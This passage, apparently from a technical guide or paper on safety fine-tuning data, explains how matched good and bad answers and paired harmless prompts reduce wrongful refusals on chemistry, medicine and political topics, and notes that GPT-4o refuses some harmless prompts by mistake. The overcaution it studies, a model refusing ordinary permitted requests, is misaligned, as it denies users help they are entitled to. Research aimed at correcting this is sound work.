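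Matched examples add information that weights can't supply. Suppose the developer writes one good answer to each of the 400 flagged prompts and gives each answer a weight of 249, the same as each rejection. Chemistry and medicine then have 59,760 units of rejection and 64,740 of acceptance. Given only the subject, the probability of rejection falls from 92% to 48%, even though the rejections keep their full weight. Getting the same result with ordinary acceptances would take about 59,760 more harmless answers on these subjects.

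Pairing a good and a bad answer to the same prompt works well when the harm is in the answer itself. For the nurse's question about paracetamol, an answer with the right dose and one with the wrong dose show the model that the dose matters. If the two answers are almost identical, however, training can make both less likely, as Razin and colleagues found with DPO. The developer should therefore check that the good answer becomes more likely during training.

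When a request has no acceptable helpful answer, the good answer in the pair is usually a refusal. The pair still links the prompt's harmless wording to refusing, so the developer also needs a harmless prompt with similar wording and a helpful answer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds pairs of prompts like this for political topics by keeping a named event or institution and changing the request. One prompt asks for a factual explanation, while the other asks the model to argue for a position or persuade people. Adding the pairs to training sharply reduced wrongful refusals near the boundary, and the model still refused most of the harmful requests. Verifying the pairs brought no significant further improvement.

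Matched prompts are easy to generate, but the generating model's refusals limit which ones are kept. Xue and colleagues kept a prompt only if GPT-4o would answer it, and tried again if it refused. This removes prompts that are still harmful, but it also removes harmless ones that GPT-4o refuses by mistake, which may be the most useful ones for training a new model. For subjects such as drug doses, a pharmacist could write the missing prompts and answers. Doing this for the 240 flagged prompts on chemistry and medicine would be much less work than reviewing the thousands of unflagged answers on the same subjects.
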